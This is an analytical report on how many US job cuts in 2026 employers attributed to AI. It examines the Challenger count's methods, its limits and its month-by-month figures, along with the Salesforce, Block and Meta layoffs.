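# AI as a stated reason for US job cuts in 2026, and what is known about programmers

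## What the figure of 121,401 job cuts counts

Employers in the United States announced 617,189 job cuts between January and October 2026, and they gave artificial intelligence as the reason for 121,401 of them, about 20%. Both figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm whose yearly totals of announced job cuts go back to 1989 and which has listed AI as a separate reason since 2023. No government agency tracks job losses caused by AI, so the firm's monthly tally, the Challenger count, is the closest thing to a national figure. Its AI figure counts the cuts that employers announce and attribute to AI, which is not the same as the number of people AI has put out of work.

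An announced job cut is a job that an employer says it will eliminate. The firm counts it in the month of the announcement, whether or not the employer later dismisses anyone. An AI-attributed cut is one that the firm files under "Artificial Intelligence" because the employer gave AI as the reason. The figure of 121,401 is the total of these cuts.

The firm released its October figures on 5 November 2026, and the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻 reported the month's total of 43,994 cuts that day in *美国10月挑战者企业裁员43994人* (2026). International Business Times' *How Many US Programmer Jobs Has AI Replaced in 2026?* (2026) gives the totals for the year through October, which match the figures published a month later. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), written for the firm, gives 692,510 cuts through November, including 75,321 in November, which leaves 617,189 for the first ten months. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍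 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese finance site 中财网, gives 142,393 AI-attributed cuts through November, including 20,992 in November, which leaves 121,401 for the first ten months.

The count is little help in answering the question in the International Business Times headline, how many programmers AI has replaced, because the firm breaks it down by industry, state and reason, but not by occupation. Technology companies announced 171,501 cuts through October, more than any other industry. But they also employ recruiters, salespeople and lawyers, and many programmers work for banks, hospitals and shops.

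AI's share of announced cuts rose steeply, from 4.5% in 2025 to 20%, but part of the rise comes from a smaller total. The 2025 total was unusual because it included large federal cuts. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Job Cuts Fall to Lowest Level in 17 Months* (2026) lists 293,753 of that year's 1,206,374 cuts under "DOGE Actions", meaning reductions among federal staff and contractors by the Department of Government Efficiency. Without them, AI's share in 2025 would have been 6%.

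### How the firm makes the count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas is an outplacement firm, which employers hire to help the people they dismiss find other work. It sells this service and executive coaching to companies and individuals. Its customers include the kind of company whose announcements it counts, and a monthly report that journalists quote is good advertising for the firm. In an interview for Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026), Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, also advised employers on which uses of AI produce benefits soonest and how to survey staff about them.

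So the firm gains from attention to layoffs, but it has a less obvious reason to overstate the AI number in particular. It reports low months as well as high ones (in October 2026 it counted 1,265 AI-attributed cuts, the fewest of any month that year). It also publishes corrections. In January 2026 it admitted that an earlier report had compared eleven months of 2025 with all of 2024, and it raised the stated increase in cuts from 54% to 62%.

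The firm's research department works from public statements and government filings, among other information, according to a July 2025 report in CFO Dive, a trade publication for finance executives. The firm's report for July 2026 also cites a union's press release and a local news article. A guide to economic releases from CME Group (2026), which runs financial exchanges, therefore describes the count too narrowly when it says the count rests on mass layoff data from state labor departments, which receive the notices that the law requires of employers before a large layoff. The researchers compile a list of separate job-cut plans. They tracked nearly 450 in October 2025, for a total of 153,074 cuts, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *October Challenger Report* (2025). That is an average of about 340 jobs per plan, and with so few plans in a month, one big company can change the total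 considerably.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *July Layoffs Plunge to 33,429, Hiring Plans Tick Up* (2026) counts each job cut under only one reason, since its 25 headings, from "Artificial Intelligence" and "Market/Economic Conditions" down to "Avian Flu", add up to exactly the 477,033 cuts announced from January to July. If a company has lost customers, hired too many people in 2021 and also bought an AI system, its cuts still go under a single heading.

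The AI category is broad. Fortune (2024) reported that the firm's early AI total included both jobs whose tasks the technology had replaced and jobs that companies cut to free money for hiring people with AI experience. The category was still broad in April 2026, when Andy Challenger said that the money for the roles was going to AI whether or not AI was replacing the individual jobs (CBS News, 2026). A company that lays off 500 people to pay for data centers can therefore add 500 cuts to the AI total even if no software has taken over their work.

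The firm "records the announced figure" when an employer states its planned cuts as a range or spreads them over several years, according to a note under the July table. The note doesn't specify which end of a range that means. The firm doesn't spread a multi-year plan over the years it covers, so jobs that will exist for some time yet can enter the count at once. In November 2026, just after the ten months in question, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble, for example, said it would reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month, their highest monthly total since at least 2012.

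The firm records each cut at the place of the layoff or at the corporate headquarters, whichever the announcement gives. This can have a large effect on state totals. In 2025 the District of Columbia had 303,778 announced cuts, almost certainly because the federal government is based there, although most federal employees work elsewhere. Ohio, where Procter & Gamble has its headquarters, led all states in November 2026 with 15,790 cuts, up from 1,380 a year earlier.

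The rule also matters for multinational companies. The state figures for July 2026 add up to the national total of 33,429, with no line for jobs abroad, so the researchers either exclude foreign jobs or assign them to a US state. The notes to the tables don't make clear which, so it is safer to describe the 121,401 as cuts announced by US-based employers than as cuts to American jobs.

### Visa and Montefiore

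In its July report, the firm used two cases to show how unclear it can be whether job cuts should be classed as due to AI. It presented one of them, the payments company Visa, as straightforward. Visa announced a 7% reduction and attributed it to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work, so the firm listed the cuts under AI.

According to Biswas (2026), reporting for Reuters on 28 July, a Visa spokesperson put the company's job cuts at about 2,600, mainly in technology and product teams. In a memo to staff, the chief executive, Ryan McInerney, wrote about efficiency and reinvesting in the company's best opportunities, and said AI was playing a key part in speeding up the change. A person familiar with the company's reasoning told Bloomberg News that AI had helped but was not the sole factor. Analysts at the investment bank Evercore ISI saw a well-run company adjusting its headcount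 and moving money to faster-growing areas.

Filing these cuts under AI was not wrong, since Visa did connect them to AI and the rule allows only one reason per cut. But the rule means that cuts AI only partly caused are counted as if AI were the only reason. If the firm recorded all 2,600 of Visa's job cuts, they made up almost a quarter of the 10,970 cuts attributed to AI in July.

The count is based on the reasons companies give, so it depends on how they word their announcements. Earlier in 2026 Mastercard, Visa's closest competitor, announced that it would lay off 4% of its global workforce, citing the need to refocus its investments. *The Visa story is not about layoffs but about two revolutions*, an article in the National University of Singapore's NUS BizBeat, points out that Mastercard did not frame the cuts in terms of AI, and concludes that invoking AI is a choice. AI quite possibly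 played much the same role at both companies, but the count can't reflect that.

Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, and its nurses' union disagree about whether AI is replacing 12 nurses. On 28 May 2026, the hospital's human resources department wrote to the 12 utilization review nurses that it would eliminate their positions in 45 days. These nurses read patients' charts and make the case to insurers that a treatment is medically necessary. Their union, the New York State Nurses Association, said in *The Bronx Needs Real Nurses, Not AI!* (2026) that the hospital was replacing them with AI-powered software from a company named Datavant. In a statement printed in Bronx Times' *Twelve Montefiore nurses laid off to be replaced by AI*, the hospital called the union's version "inaccurate and misleading". One of the nurses told the paper that, according to management, Datavant was not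 actually AI. When asked, a hospital spokesperson said the tools were a nonclinical program for paperwork. Truthdig's *New York City Nurses Say AI Is Replacing Them* noted that the spokesperson did not address whether the program uses AI.

The label mattered to both sides because, according to the firm, the hospital's new contract would require it to meet with union leaders if it replaced workers with AI software. The firm's researchers found that Datavant's website advertises AI tools, but they saw no clear statement from the hospital about which product it was using. They filed the 12 jobs under "Technological Update (possibly AI)".

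The firm uses that heading only when a company names new technology as the main reason for its layoffs and alludes to AI without tying it directly to the cuts. Montefiore doesn't quite fit, because the union named the technology and the employer disputed the account. On a strict reading, the 12 jobs might have been listed under "No Reason Provided". The choice still seems sensible, but it was a judgment by the firm's staff, who presumably make similar ones that go unreported.

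### How much the borderline heading matters

Twelve jobs make no difference to a national total. The heading that received them, however, held 20,219 cuts in 2025.

| Heading | All of 2025 | January to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence | 54,836 | 112,713 |
| Technological Update (possibly AI) | 20,219 | 12 |
| The two together | 75,055 | 112,725 |
| No Reason Provided | 21,918 | 1,837 |
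| All announced cuts | 1,206,374 | 477,033 |

If all 20,219 cuts belonged under AI, the AI total for 2025 would rise by 37%, from 54,836 to 75,055, and its share of all cuts would rise from 4.5% to 6.2%. The 121,401 cuts through October 2026 would then be 1.6 times the 2025 total, rather than 2.2 times. This is the largest effect that reclassifying these cuts could have, since some of the jobs surely went to ordinary software or machinery.

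The Montefiore nurses are the only entry under "possibly AI" in the first seven months of 2026. The heading has nearly disappeared, apparently because employers' wording has changed. CFO Dive reported that technology-related factors accounted for about 20,000 announced cuts in the first half of 2025, and that employers explicitly attributed only 75 to AI. Andy Challenger suspected at the time that employers were using the phrase "technological update" for some AI cuts, and said that some companies didn't want press about it. A year later he said their messaging had "swung from hedging to aggressively citing" AI. His explanation was that naming AI can win over investors, even while it puts off current and future employees.

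Part of the increase between 2025 and 2026 is therefore probably a change in what companies were willing to put in an announcement. That change can't account for most of the increase through this heading alone, because the two technology headings together went from 75,055 cuts in the twelve months of 2025 to 112,725 in seven months of 2026. Adding all the 2025 cuts for which employers gave no reason would raise that year's total only to 96,973. Employers may also have listed AI cuts in 2025 under "Restructuring" (133,611) or "Cost-Cutting" (81,392), but nobody outside those companies can say how many.

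### What the count leaves out and what it can overstate

Most people who lose a job in the United States do so without a public announcement, so the Challenger count misses them. *AI layoffs are looking more and more like corporate fiction* (Lichtenberg, 2026), published in Fortune, summarizes a briefing by the consultancy Oxford Economics, which estimated that 1.5 to 1.8 million US workers lose their jobs in any given month. The Challenger count, for all reasons, averaged about 62,000 a month from January to October 2026. CME Group warns that the count omits jobs that employers eliminate in small batches over a longer time. For example, a design studio that lets two illustrators go because it now uses an image generator will rarely appear in the count.

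The count also excludes jobs that employers never fill. A company that stops replacing people who leave, or cancels ten openings for junior staff because a software agent does the work, has cut nobody and usually announces nothing. This may be a serious gap for AI in particular, because leaving posts vacant is the least noticeable way to save labor. The count does include reductions that a company announces and then achieves by attrition.

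The figure may miss job cuts at contractors whose clients replace them with AI. Andy Challenger has observed that companies under pressure tend to cut vendors and outside services before their own staff. If a bank replaced a contracted call center with a chatbot, the call center operator would announce the layoffs and could truthfully give the lost contract as the reason. Challenger's firm listed 40,758 cuts under "Contract Loss" from January to July 2026, but it is unknown whether AI caused any of them.

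Some employers know that AI played a part in their job cuts but don't say so. As early as 2024, the firm said its AI total was "certainly undercounting" the true number. Andy Challenger expects the problem to get worse as governments begin to regulate, because companies will word their announcements more carefully. Several attempts at an official count have the same problem because they also rely on employers to report AI layoffs.

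The count can also be too high, because employers don't carry out every cut they announce. Peter Cappelli, a professor of management at the Wharton School, told Fortune about research on "phantom layoffs," in which companies noticed that their share price rose when they announced job cuts, so they announced cuts that they did not make. He said this stopped working a few decades ago, once investors caught on. The research is therefore weak evidence about 2026, but if companies did this again, the count would include those cuts, because it records plans and not outcomes.

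Cappelli also advised people to read past the headline to what the company says, which is often something like "We expect that AI will cover this work." This is a forecast. If it is wrong and the company hires people again a year later, AI never did the jobs, even though the cuts attributed to it were announced and perhaps carried out.

Employers may also cite AI to make layoffs look like good news, a practice known as AI washing. Oxford Economics suspected that some firms were doing this because investors would rather hear about new technology than about weak demand or past over-hiring. It argued that if AI were replacing labor on a large scale, output per remaining worker should be growing faster, and in January 2026 it generally wasn't. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labor market data firm Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October that mass replacement of workers did not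 show up in the labor data. Both points are evidence against a displacement far larger than the 121,401 cuts, but they are less useful for checking the figure itself. Well over a million people in the US lose their jobs every month, so even if employers gave the true reason for all 121,401 cuts over ten months, those cuts could barely register in national statistics.

The number of jobs lost to AI could be higher or lower than 121,401. Some of the cuts counted may have had other causes or may never happen, and the count also omits some losses. Nobody has measured these exaggerations or omissions, and they concern different employers and jobs, so one can't assume that they cancel out.

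### Announced cuts, layoffs and net job losses

A layoff happens when an employer dismisses someone because it no longer wants the job done, or no longer wants to pay for it. Many announced cuts end in layoffs, but not all. According to a note in the firm's report for December 2025, some of the reductions are workers who will accept early retirement or other special terms for leaving. In 2026 the firm listed voluntary severance and buyouts under their own heading, with 9,819 cuts through July. Even a named person whose job is cut may stay on the payroll. The letter to the Montefiore nurses included a promise to look for suitable positions elsewhere in the hospital system during the 45 days.

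The Challenger count does not measure net job loss, which is the fall in the number of jobs after new ones are included. Most people have net loss in mind when they ask whether AI is destroying work. Visa had about 34,100 employees in its 2025 fiscal year, 8% more than the year before, an increase of roughly 2,500 jobs. A cut of 2,600 returns the company to about its earlier size. The asset manager BlackRock announced cuts in early 2024, in a memo that also mentioned technologies about to transform its industry, but still expected to end the year with more employees.

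The firm also tallies hiring plans, and counted 107,500 from January to July 2026, up 25% from the same months of 2025. Subtracting that figure from the cuts would be misleading. Employers seldom announce ordinary hiring, so the difference would mostly reflect what companies choose to announce.

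## The count month by month, 2023 to November 2026

AI first appeared as a reason in the Challenger count in May 2023, when employers cited it for about 3,900 job cuts. By the end of November 2026 the running total was 214,218, and two thirds of that came from 2026. The monthly figure fell from 38,579 in May 2026 to 1,265 in October, then rose to 20,992 in November.

The table below compares AI-attributed cuts with all announced cuts. The totals for all cuts up to July 2026 come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), and the August and September totals come from CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in August fell to their lowest level in 4 years* (2026) and *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026). Some of the AI figures are differences between running totals, so 2023 and 2024 share a row, as do August and September 2026. The January 2026 figure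 is approximate because it is calculated from a rounded share, 7% of that month's cuts, and February's figure is what remains after subtracting January's.

| Period | AI-attributed cuts | All announced cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 and 2024 | 16,989 | 1,483,035 | 1% |
| January to September 2025 | 17,375 | 946,426 | 2% |
| October 2025 | 31,039 | 153,074 | 20% |
| November 2025 | 6,280 | 71,321 | 9% |
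| December 2025 | 142 | 35,553 | 0.4% |
| **All of 2025** | **54,836** | **1,206,374** | **4.5%** |
| January 2026 | about 7,600 | 108,435 | 7% |
| February 2026 | about 4,700 | 48,307 | 10% |
| March 2026 | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April 2026 | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May 2026 | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June 2026 | 14,029 | 45,849 | 31% |
| July 2026 | 10,970 | 33,429 | 33% |
| August and September 2026 | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
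| October 2026 | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| **January to October 2026** | **121,401** | **617,189** | **20%** |
| November 2026 | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |
| **January to November 2026** | **142,393** | **692,510** | **21%** |

### Why the monthly figures jump

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI has been uneven from the start. More than half of the 2023 and 2024 total came in just two months, May 2023 and September 2024. CME Group puts the September figure at 5,616. Employers attributed 17,375 cuts to AI in the first nine months of 2025, including 7,000 in September, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *September Job Cuts Fall 37% From August* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported another 31,039 in October. The monthly figure had fallen to 142 by December.

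A few big plans can cause swings of this size. The firm may have counted all 2,600 of Visa's job cuts in its AI figure for July 2026. If so, and Visa had waited until October to announce them, July's figure would have been about 8,400 instead of 10,970 and October's would have tripled, with no change in Visa's use of AI.

Adding the months into quarters doesn't make the trend much clearer. Job cuts attributed to AI totaled 27,645 in the first quarter of 2026, 74,098 in the second and 18,393 in the third. These totals don't show that AI began replacing workers in earnest in the second quarter or stopped in the third.

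Comparisons between years also depend on the month in which they end. Through September, the 2026 AI total was almost seven times that of the same months of 2025. Through October, it was only two and a half times as large, because AI-attributed cuts were very high in October 2025 and very low in October 2026. The statement that these cuts "more than doubled" is correct with either cut-off.

### March to May 2026

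Employers attributed 121,401 job cuts to AI in the first ten months of the year. They announced 75,410 of these, or 62%, in March, April and May, compared with 39% of cuts for all reasons. The May count was 38,579, almost a third of the ten-month AI total and the most in any month since the firm began tracking AI as a reason.

Technology companies accounted for most of the spring increase. They announced 33,361 cuts in April, 40% of that month's total, according to CME Group. In May they announced 38,242, the most for the industry since August 2024. That is very close to the number of cuts attributed to AI that month, but they are not all the same cuts, because some technology companies gave other reasons and some employers in other industries named AI. Financial technology, which the firm lists as a separate industry, announced 5,731 cuts in May, and Blumenfeld writes that most of them cited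 AI.

Blumenfeld's report for May doesn't name the employers, so the cuts can be traced only to industries. 中财网 lists the payments company Block, Snap (which makes Snapchat) and the software maker Atlassian among the technology companies that announced large AI-related layoffs in 2026, but it gives no dates, so their cuts may belong to other months.

The technology industry also announced 11,250 planned hires in May, more than any other industry. Some of the companies cutting jobs may have been changing the mix of people they employ, although the industry totals don't show whether the same companies were both cutting jobs and hiring.

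After July, technology companies announced fewer cuts and also seem to have blamed AI for a smaller share of them. AI-attributed cuts in all industries were close in number to total technology cuts in June (14,029 and 15,503) and July (10,970 and 9,867). In September technology cuts rose 77% from the month before, to 10,799, according to 李 (2026), in *美国9月企业裁员人数创四年同期新低，但招聘意愿降至十五年同期低谷*. But for August and September together, there were only 7,423 AI-attributed cuts in all industries, compared with 16,902 technology cuts. In October technology companies announced 5,576 cuts. Even if all 1,265 AI-attributed cuts that month were at technology companies, more than three quarters of the industry's cuts had some other stated reason.

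So a pause in technology layoffs doesn't fully explain the low autumn count. Either the reasons for the cuts had changed or companies had become less willing to name AI, and the count doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why total cuts fell while AI-attributed cuts rose

Blake (2026) reported in *List of companies laying off employees in December* that announced cuts for all reasons fell 44%, from 1,099,500 in the first ten months of 2025 to 617,189 in the same months of 2026. AI-attributed cuts rose from 48,414 to 121,401 between the same two periods.

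Most of the drop comes from the federal government. The DOGE cuts of 2025 all came in the first ten months of that year and equal 61% of the drop. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed another 20,976 cuts to "DOGE Downstream Impact", meaning jobs lost at private and non-profit organizations when their federal funding ended. Very little of this recurred in 2026. Through July, governments at all levels had announced 20,752 cuts, down from 292,294 a year earlier.

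Without the DOGE cuts, the 2025 total would have been 805,747 and the fall to 2026 would still have been 23%. Retailers, for example, announced 12,946 cuts from January to July 2026, down from 80,487 in the same months of 2025. Employers also attributed fewer cuts to market and economic conditions, about 13,000 a month from January to July 2026, compared with about 23,000 a month in the first nine months of 2025.

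Some employers probably moved cuts from those older headings to AI, but relabeling can't account for most of the decline. Excluding both the DOGE cuts and the AI-attributed ones, announced cuts fell by 261,545 between the two ten-month periods, while AI-attributed cuts rose by 72,987. Even if the whole AI increase came from relabeling, it would explain only 28% of that decline.

AI's share rose from 4.4% to 19.7% over the same period. Taking the DOGE cuts out of 2025 lifts that year's share to 6.0%. Replacing 2025's AI-attributed cuts with the 121,401 of 2026, and leaving the other cuts alone, brings it to 13.8%. The decline in those other cuts accounts for the remaining rise to 19.7%. On this reckoning about half of the increase in AI's share comes from employers naming AI for more jobs. (The split would be somewhat different if one took the steps in another order.)

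Layoffs in 2026 were not heavy by the standards of the whole series, which averaged 752,194 announced cuts a year from 1989 to 2025 and reached 1,956,876 in 2001. Blumenfeld noted in the May report that, without the federal distortion, 2026 was running roughly level with 2024.

### Cuts by industry

The following figures cover cuts for all reasons. They come from Blumenfeld's report for November.

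| Industry | Cuts, January to November 2026 | Change from the same months of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 178,450 | up 16% |
| Consumer products | 51,131 | up 18% |
| Transportation | 45,685 | up 172% |
| Health care and health products | 45,082 | down 7% |
| Food | 41,912 | up 23% |
| Government | 23,794 | down 92% |
| Warehousing | 21,355 | down 77% |
| Retail | 20,932 | down 77% |
| Financial technology | 15,034 | up 254% |
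| Insurance | 13,921 | up 133% |

An industry's job cuts can rise sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas attributed the rise in transportation to high costs and changing trade conditions. Health care employers announced 34,426 cuts in the first seven months of 2026, none of which were attributed to AI. By July 2026, the firm had found only one AI-attributed plan in the industry, for 39 jobs at a California telehealth provider in October 2025.

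Job cuts in technology have risen 16%, much less than cuts attributed to AI. Through May, technology cuts were 66% above the previous year, but most of that difference has since disappeared because the following months were quieter and cuts were high in autumn 2025.

### Which reason led the year

AI was the most cited reason for job cuts in every month from March to July 2026. By the end of July, employers had cited it for 112,713 cuts that year, compared with 90,075 for market and economic conditions and 84,630 for closings. AI still led for the year through September, with about 21% of all cuts, according to 李, although market and economic conditions came first in September itself.

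The order after that is uncertain. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) reported that market and economic conditions were also the leading reason for cuts in October and November, with 25,107 cuts in November. That category would have needed 31,326 cuts from August through October, or 22% of all cuts in those months, to catch up with AI by the end of October. It would have needed only 27,211 in the same three months, or 19%, to catch up by the end of November.

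Its share was 19% from January to July and 24% in July alone, so it may have overtaken AI by November. It is safe to call AI the leading reason for 2026 through September, but not through October or November.

### The rebound in November

Employers attributed 20,992 cuts to AI in November, more than sixteen times October's figure and the most since May. Andy Challenger told reporters that AI was back "in a big way" after three quiet months. He said consumer product makers and insurers were now citing it, as well as technology companies.

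Procter & Gamble named AI among the reasons for its plan to shrink its product-supply workforce by 2030, and the insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its job cuts, according to Human Resources Director. 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026) reports that Andy Challenger also pointed to both companies on the radio program Marketplace Morning Report.

The firm very probably counted Procter & Gamble's plan under AI. The firm's spokesman cited consumer product makers when explaining the AI figure, which would be hard to reach without their cuts. Technology companies and insurers together announced 12,660 cuts in November for all reasons, so even if all of those were attributed to AI, another 8,332 would have to come from other industries.

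The state and industry totals roughly indicate the size of the two plans. Cuts by consumer products companies were 14,503 higher than in November 2025, and cuts in Ohio, Procter & Gamble's home state, were 14,410 higher. Insurance cuts rose by 5,062, and cuts in Illinois, Allstate's home state, rose by 5,102. The similar industry and state increases suggest that one company accounts for most of each pair. If so, and if the firm counting the cuts attributed both plans entirely to AI, Procter & Gamble and Allstate accounted for about 19,500 of November's 20,992 AI-attributed cuts.

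This is an estimate from indirect evidence, and other employers in the two states could have contributed, but it is a reason for caution about how far AI-attributed cuts have spread. Insurance had its highest monthly total on record, above the 5,459 cuts of November 2008, and a single company could have accounted for it. Companies outside the technology industry had also named AI before November, including financial technology firms in May and Visa in July.

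### Goldman Sachs's higher total

The Challenger count had reached 193,226 AI-attributed cuts by the end of October 2026. Fortune reported in December 2026 that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 8% more than the Challenger count, though the two seem to measure the same thing.

The dates don't explain the gap, because the first AI-attributed cuts in the Challenger count also date from May 2023. Goldman Sachs might have included some of the cuts that Challenger's firm classified as "Technological Update (possibly AI)", but not all of them, since adding that whole category would bring the total to about 213,500. The bank might also have treated foreign jobs or multi-year plans differently. These explanations can't be separated without its list of layoffs. The two totals are close enough to suggest that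 both rely largely on the same company announcements. If so, their agreement is not independent evidence that AI caused the cuts.

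## Three companies that tied job cuts to AI

Salesforce, Block and Meta together cut about 16,000 jobs in 2025 and 2026 and linked the cuts to AI in different ways. Salesforce, which makes software for sales and customer service, said AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) were already answering its customers' questions. Block, the payments company that owns Square and Cash App, expected that a much smaller staff with AI tools could do the work. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, wanted to offset the cost of its other investments, chiefly in AI.

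Andy Challenger mentioned all of these in his firm's report for June 2026. He said of AI that companies were "restructuring around it, automating roles, and reallocating budgets toward new capabilities" (quoted in Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company*, 2026). He had already said in April that the money for the roles was moving to AI even where AI was not doing the work.

| Company | Jobs cut | Share of staff | What "because of AI" mainly meant | Evidence for this reading |
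|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesforce | about 4,000, during 2025 | 44% of customer support | AI already did the task | Fairly strong, but from the company itself |
| Block | over 4,000, February 2026 | about 40% of the company | Managers expected a smaller team to suffice | Strong |
| Meta | about 8,000, May 2026 | 10% of the company | Payroll cuts would help to pay for AI | Strong, though managers also hoped AI would do the work |

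### Salesforce

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, said on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show* at the end of August 2025 that he had cut his support staff "from 9,000 heads to about 5,000, because I need less heads", according to Mitchell (2025), in *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*. The cuts had taken place over about eight months. They removed 44% of support jobs but only about 5% of all jobs at the company, which had more than 76,400 staff in January 2025, according to Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce*.

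Benioff said the agents had handled 1.5 million customer conversations while human staff handled about the same number, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. If the total number of conversations stayed roughly level, human staff had about half as many to handle, which fits a 44% reduction in staff. Neither Block nor Meta offered anything as specific about work that AI had taken over.

The savings were smaller than the headcount figures suggest. *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs* (Shein, 2025) reports that support costs had fallen by 17% since the start of 2025. Part of the gap is probably due to timing, since people who left in June still drew half a year's pay. The AI agents also cost money to run, and customers still need people for the harder questions.

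Benioff's account calls for caution, partly because Salesforce sells these agents, under the name Agentforce, and a successful trial on its own support desk helps advertise them. A former employee called his story a lie in a widely shared LinkedIn post and wrote that the company's AI was "not ready for primetime". FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, from the venture capital firm Boldstart, suggested that the cuts could also reflect pressure from activist investors, shareholders who push managers for changes such as lower costs. Weak sales are a less likely explanation, because quarterly revenue had grown 10% from a year earlier, to $10.25 billion.

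Salesforce told journalists that it had moved hundreds of support workers into sales, professional services and customer success, but that does not account for most of the 4,000 lost support jobs. There seem to be no reports that the company has rebuilt its support team since then.

ServiceNow, a Salesforce competitor, kept its headcount steady although its own agents handled 75% of customer queries. So even when AI takes over a task, managers still decide whether to cut jobs, move people or take on more work. They can also hire fewer people, which the Challenger count doesn't include. In an earlier interview with Bartlett, Benioff said that Salesforce might hire no new engineers in 2025 because agents had made the existing ones so productive, according to ITPro's *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*.

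### Block

Jack Dorsey, who runs Block, announced on 26 February 2026 that the company would cut its staff from over 10,000 to just under 6,000. "Intelligence tools have changed what it means to build and run a company," he wrote in Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, adding that a significantly smaller team with those tools "can do more and do it better". He expected most companies to reach the same conclusion within a year. Employers attributed about 4,700 job cuts to AI in February, so Block probably accounted for most of them.

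Dorsey later explained on a podcast how he and his colleagues chose the number. According to *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (Burleigh, 2026), they tried the newest AI tools over the winter holidays and then asked how many people Block would need if they were building it today. They worked out the minimum staff needed to keep the service running, then to satisfy regulators, and finally to keep Block's promises to investors while rebuilding the company around AI. They left some margin in case they had made mistakes, "which we did," Dorsey said. The decision took about three weeks.

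These questions were all about how few people the company could manage with, not which tasks AI had already taken over, and the answers were forecasts. Dorsey wrote that Block was "already seeing it internally", and the company had built its own AI tool, Goose. But when he explained the cuts, he gave no figures for the work AI was doing. His account is therefore strong evidence that Block's managers expected a smaller team to be enough, but it is weak evidence that AI was doing the work of 4,000 people.

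He did not say in the letter which roles would be cut. Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the cuts included people hired to work on AI.

Block had also been shrinking for two years before it gave AI as a reason for job cuts. It employed 13,000 people in late 2023, when Dorsey wrote that the company had grown much faster than its business and revenue. It cut about 1,000 jobs in January 2024 and 931 in March 2025, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. On 7 February 2026, less than three weeks before Block announced the cuts it tied to AI, *Dorsey’s Block cutting up to 10% of staff in efficiency push* (Mascarenhas and Mason, 2026) reported another round under a headline that didn't mention AI. Bloomberg's *Jack Dorsey’s Block Slashes Nearly Half Its Staff in AI Bet* (2026) noted that the company had been restructuring since 2024 while its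 share price lagged.

Dorsey conceded that Block "over-hired during covid" because he had built separate structures for Square and Cash App, but said the company had corrected this in mid-2024. He also said criticism of the over-hiring ignored the complexity that lending, banking and installment payments had added, according to Fox Business' *Jack Dorsey cuts nearly half of Block workforce amid major AI overhaul*. Months later, he gave another reason for the cuts. In December, Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026) reported that he complained the chain of command slowed down information and said he preferred a company with fewer bosses. A company could want fewer layers of management without using AI, although Dorsey thinks AI makes them unnecessary.

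Block's business has done well since. Dorsey said in August that the company was developing and shipping products faster (Adams, 2026, *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services*). Third-quarter gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier, and Block raised its forecast for the year to $12.63 billion, from $12.20 billion in February. Adjusted operating income, a measure of profit that excludes restructuring charges and some other costs, rose 92% to $923 million.

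Block's job cuts probably contributed more to its rise in operating income than 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) suggests. It attributes the rise almost entirely to Cash App's lending business. Block expects the February restructuring to save $800 million to $900 million a year, or $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Adjusted operating income in the third quarter was $443 million higher than a year earlier, so the savings could account for about half of the increase if they had reached their full rate by then.

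But Block's good results after such a large cut don't show whether AI made it possible. One would expect the same results if AI tools let 6,000 people do the work of 10,000, or if Block had already employed thousands more people than it needed. The results do make weak demand an unlikely reason for the cuts.

### Meta

Janelle Gale, Meta's chief people officer, told staff on 23 April 2026 that the company would lay off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its workforce, on 20 May and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled. She wrote in a memo, which Meta confirmed as genuine, that the cuts were meant to make Meta more efficient and to "offset the other investments we're making", according to OPB's *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff* (2026).

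Gale didn't name AI in that explanation, but there is little doubt she meant investments in AI. Meta planned to spend $115 billion to $135 billion in 2026 on AI infrastructure such as data centers and chips, up from capital spending of $72.2 billion in 2025, according to HCAMag's *Meta to cut 10% of its workforce*. The article attributes the pressure to this spending plan, not to poor earnings.

The layoffs could cover only a small part of Meta's planned increase in spending. If each job cost Meta $500,000 a year, including shares and benefits, cutting 8,000 jobs would save $4 billion a year, and leaving the 6,000 roles empty would save another $3 billion. The planned increase was at least $43 billion, about six times the combined savings. The savings matter more to reported profit than this comparison suggests, because accountants spread the cost of a data center over many years but count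 salaries in full immediately. Even so, Meta could have afforded to keep these people but chose to spend the money on computing.

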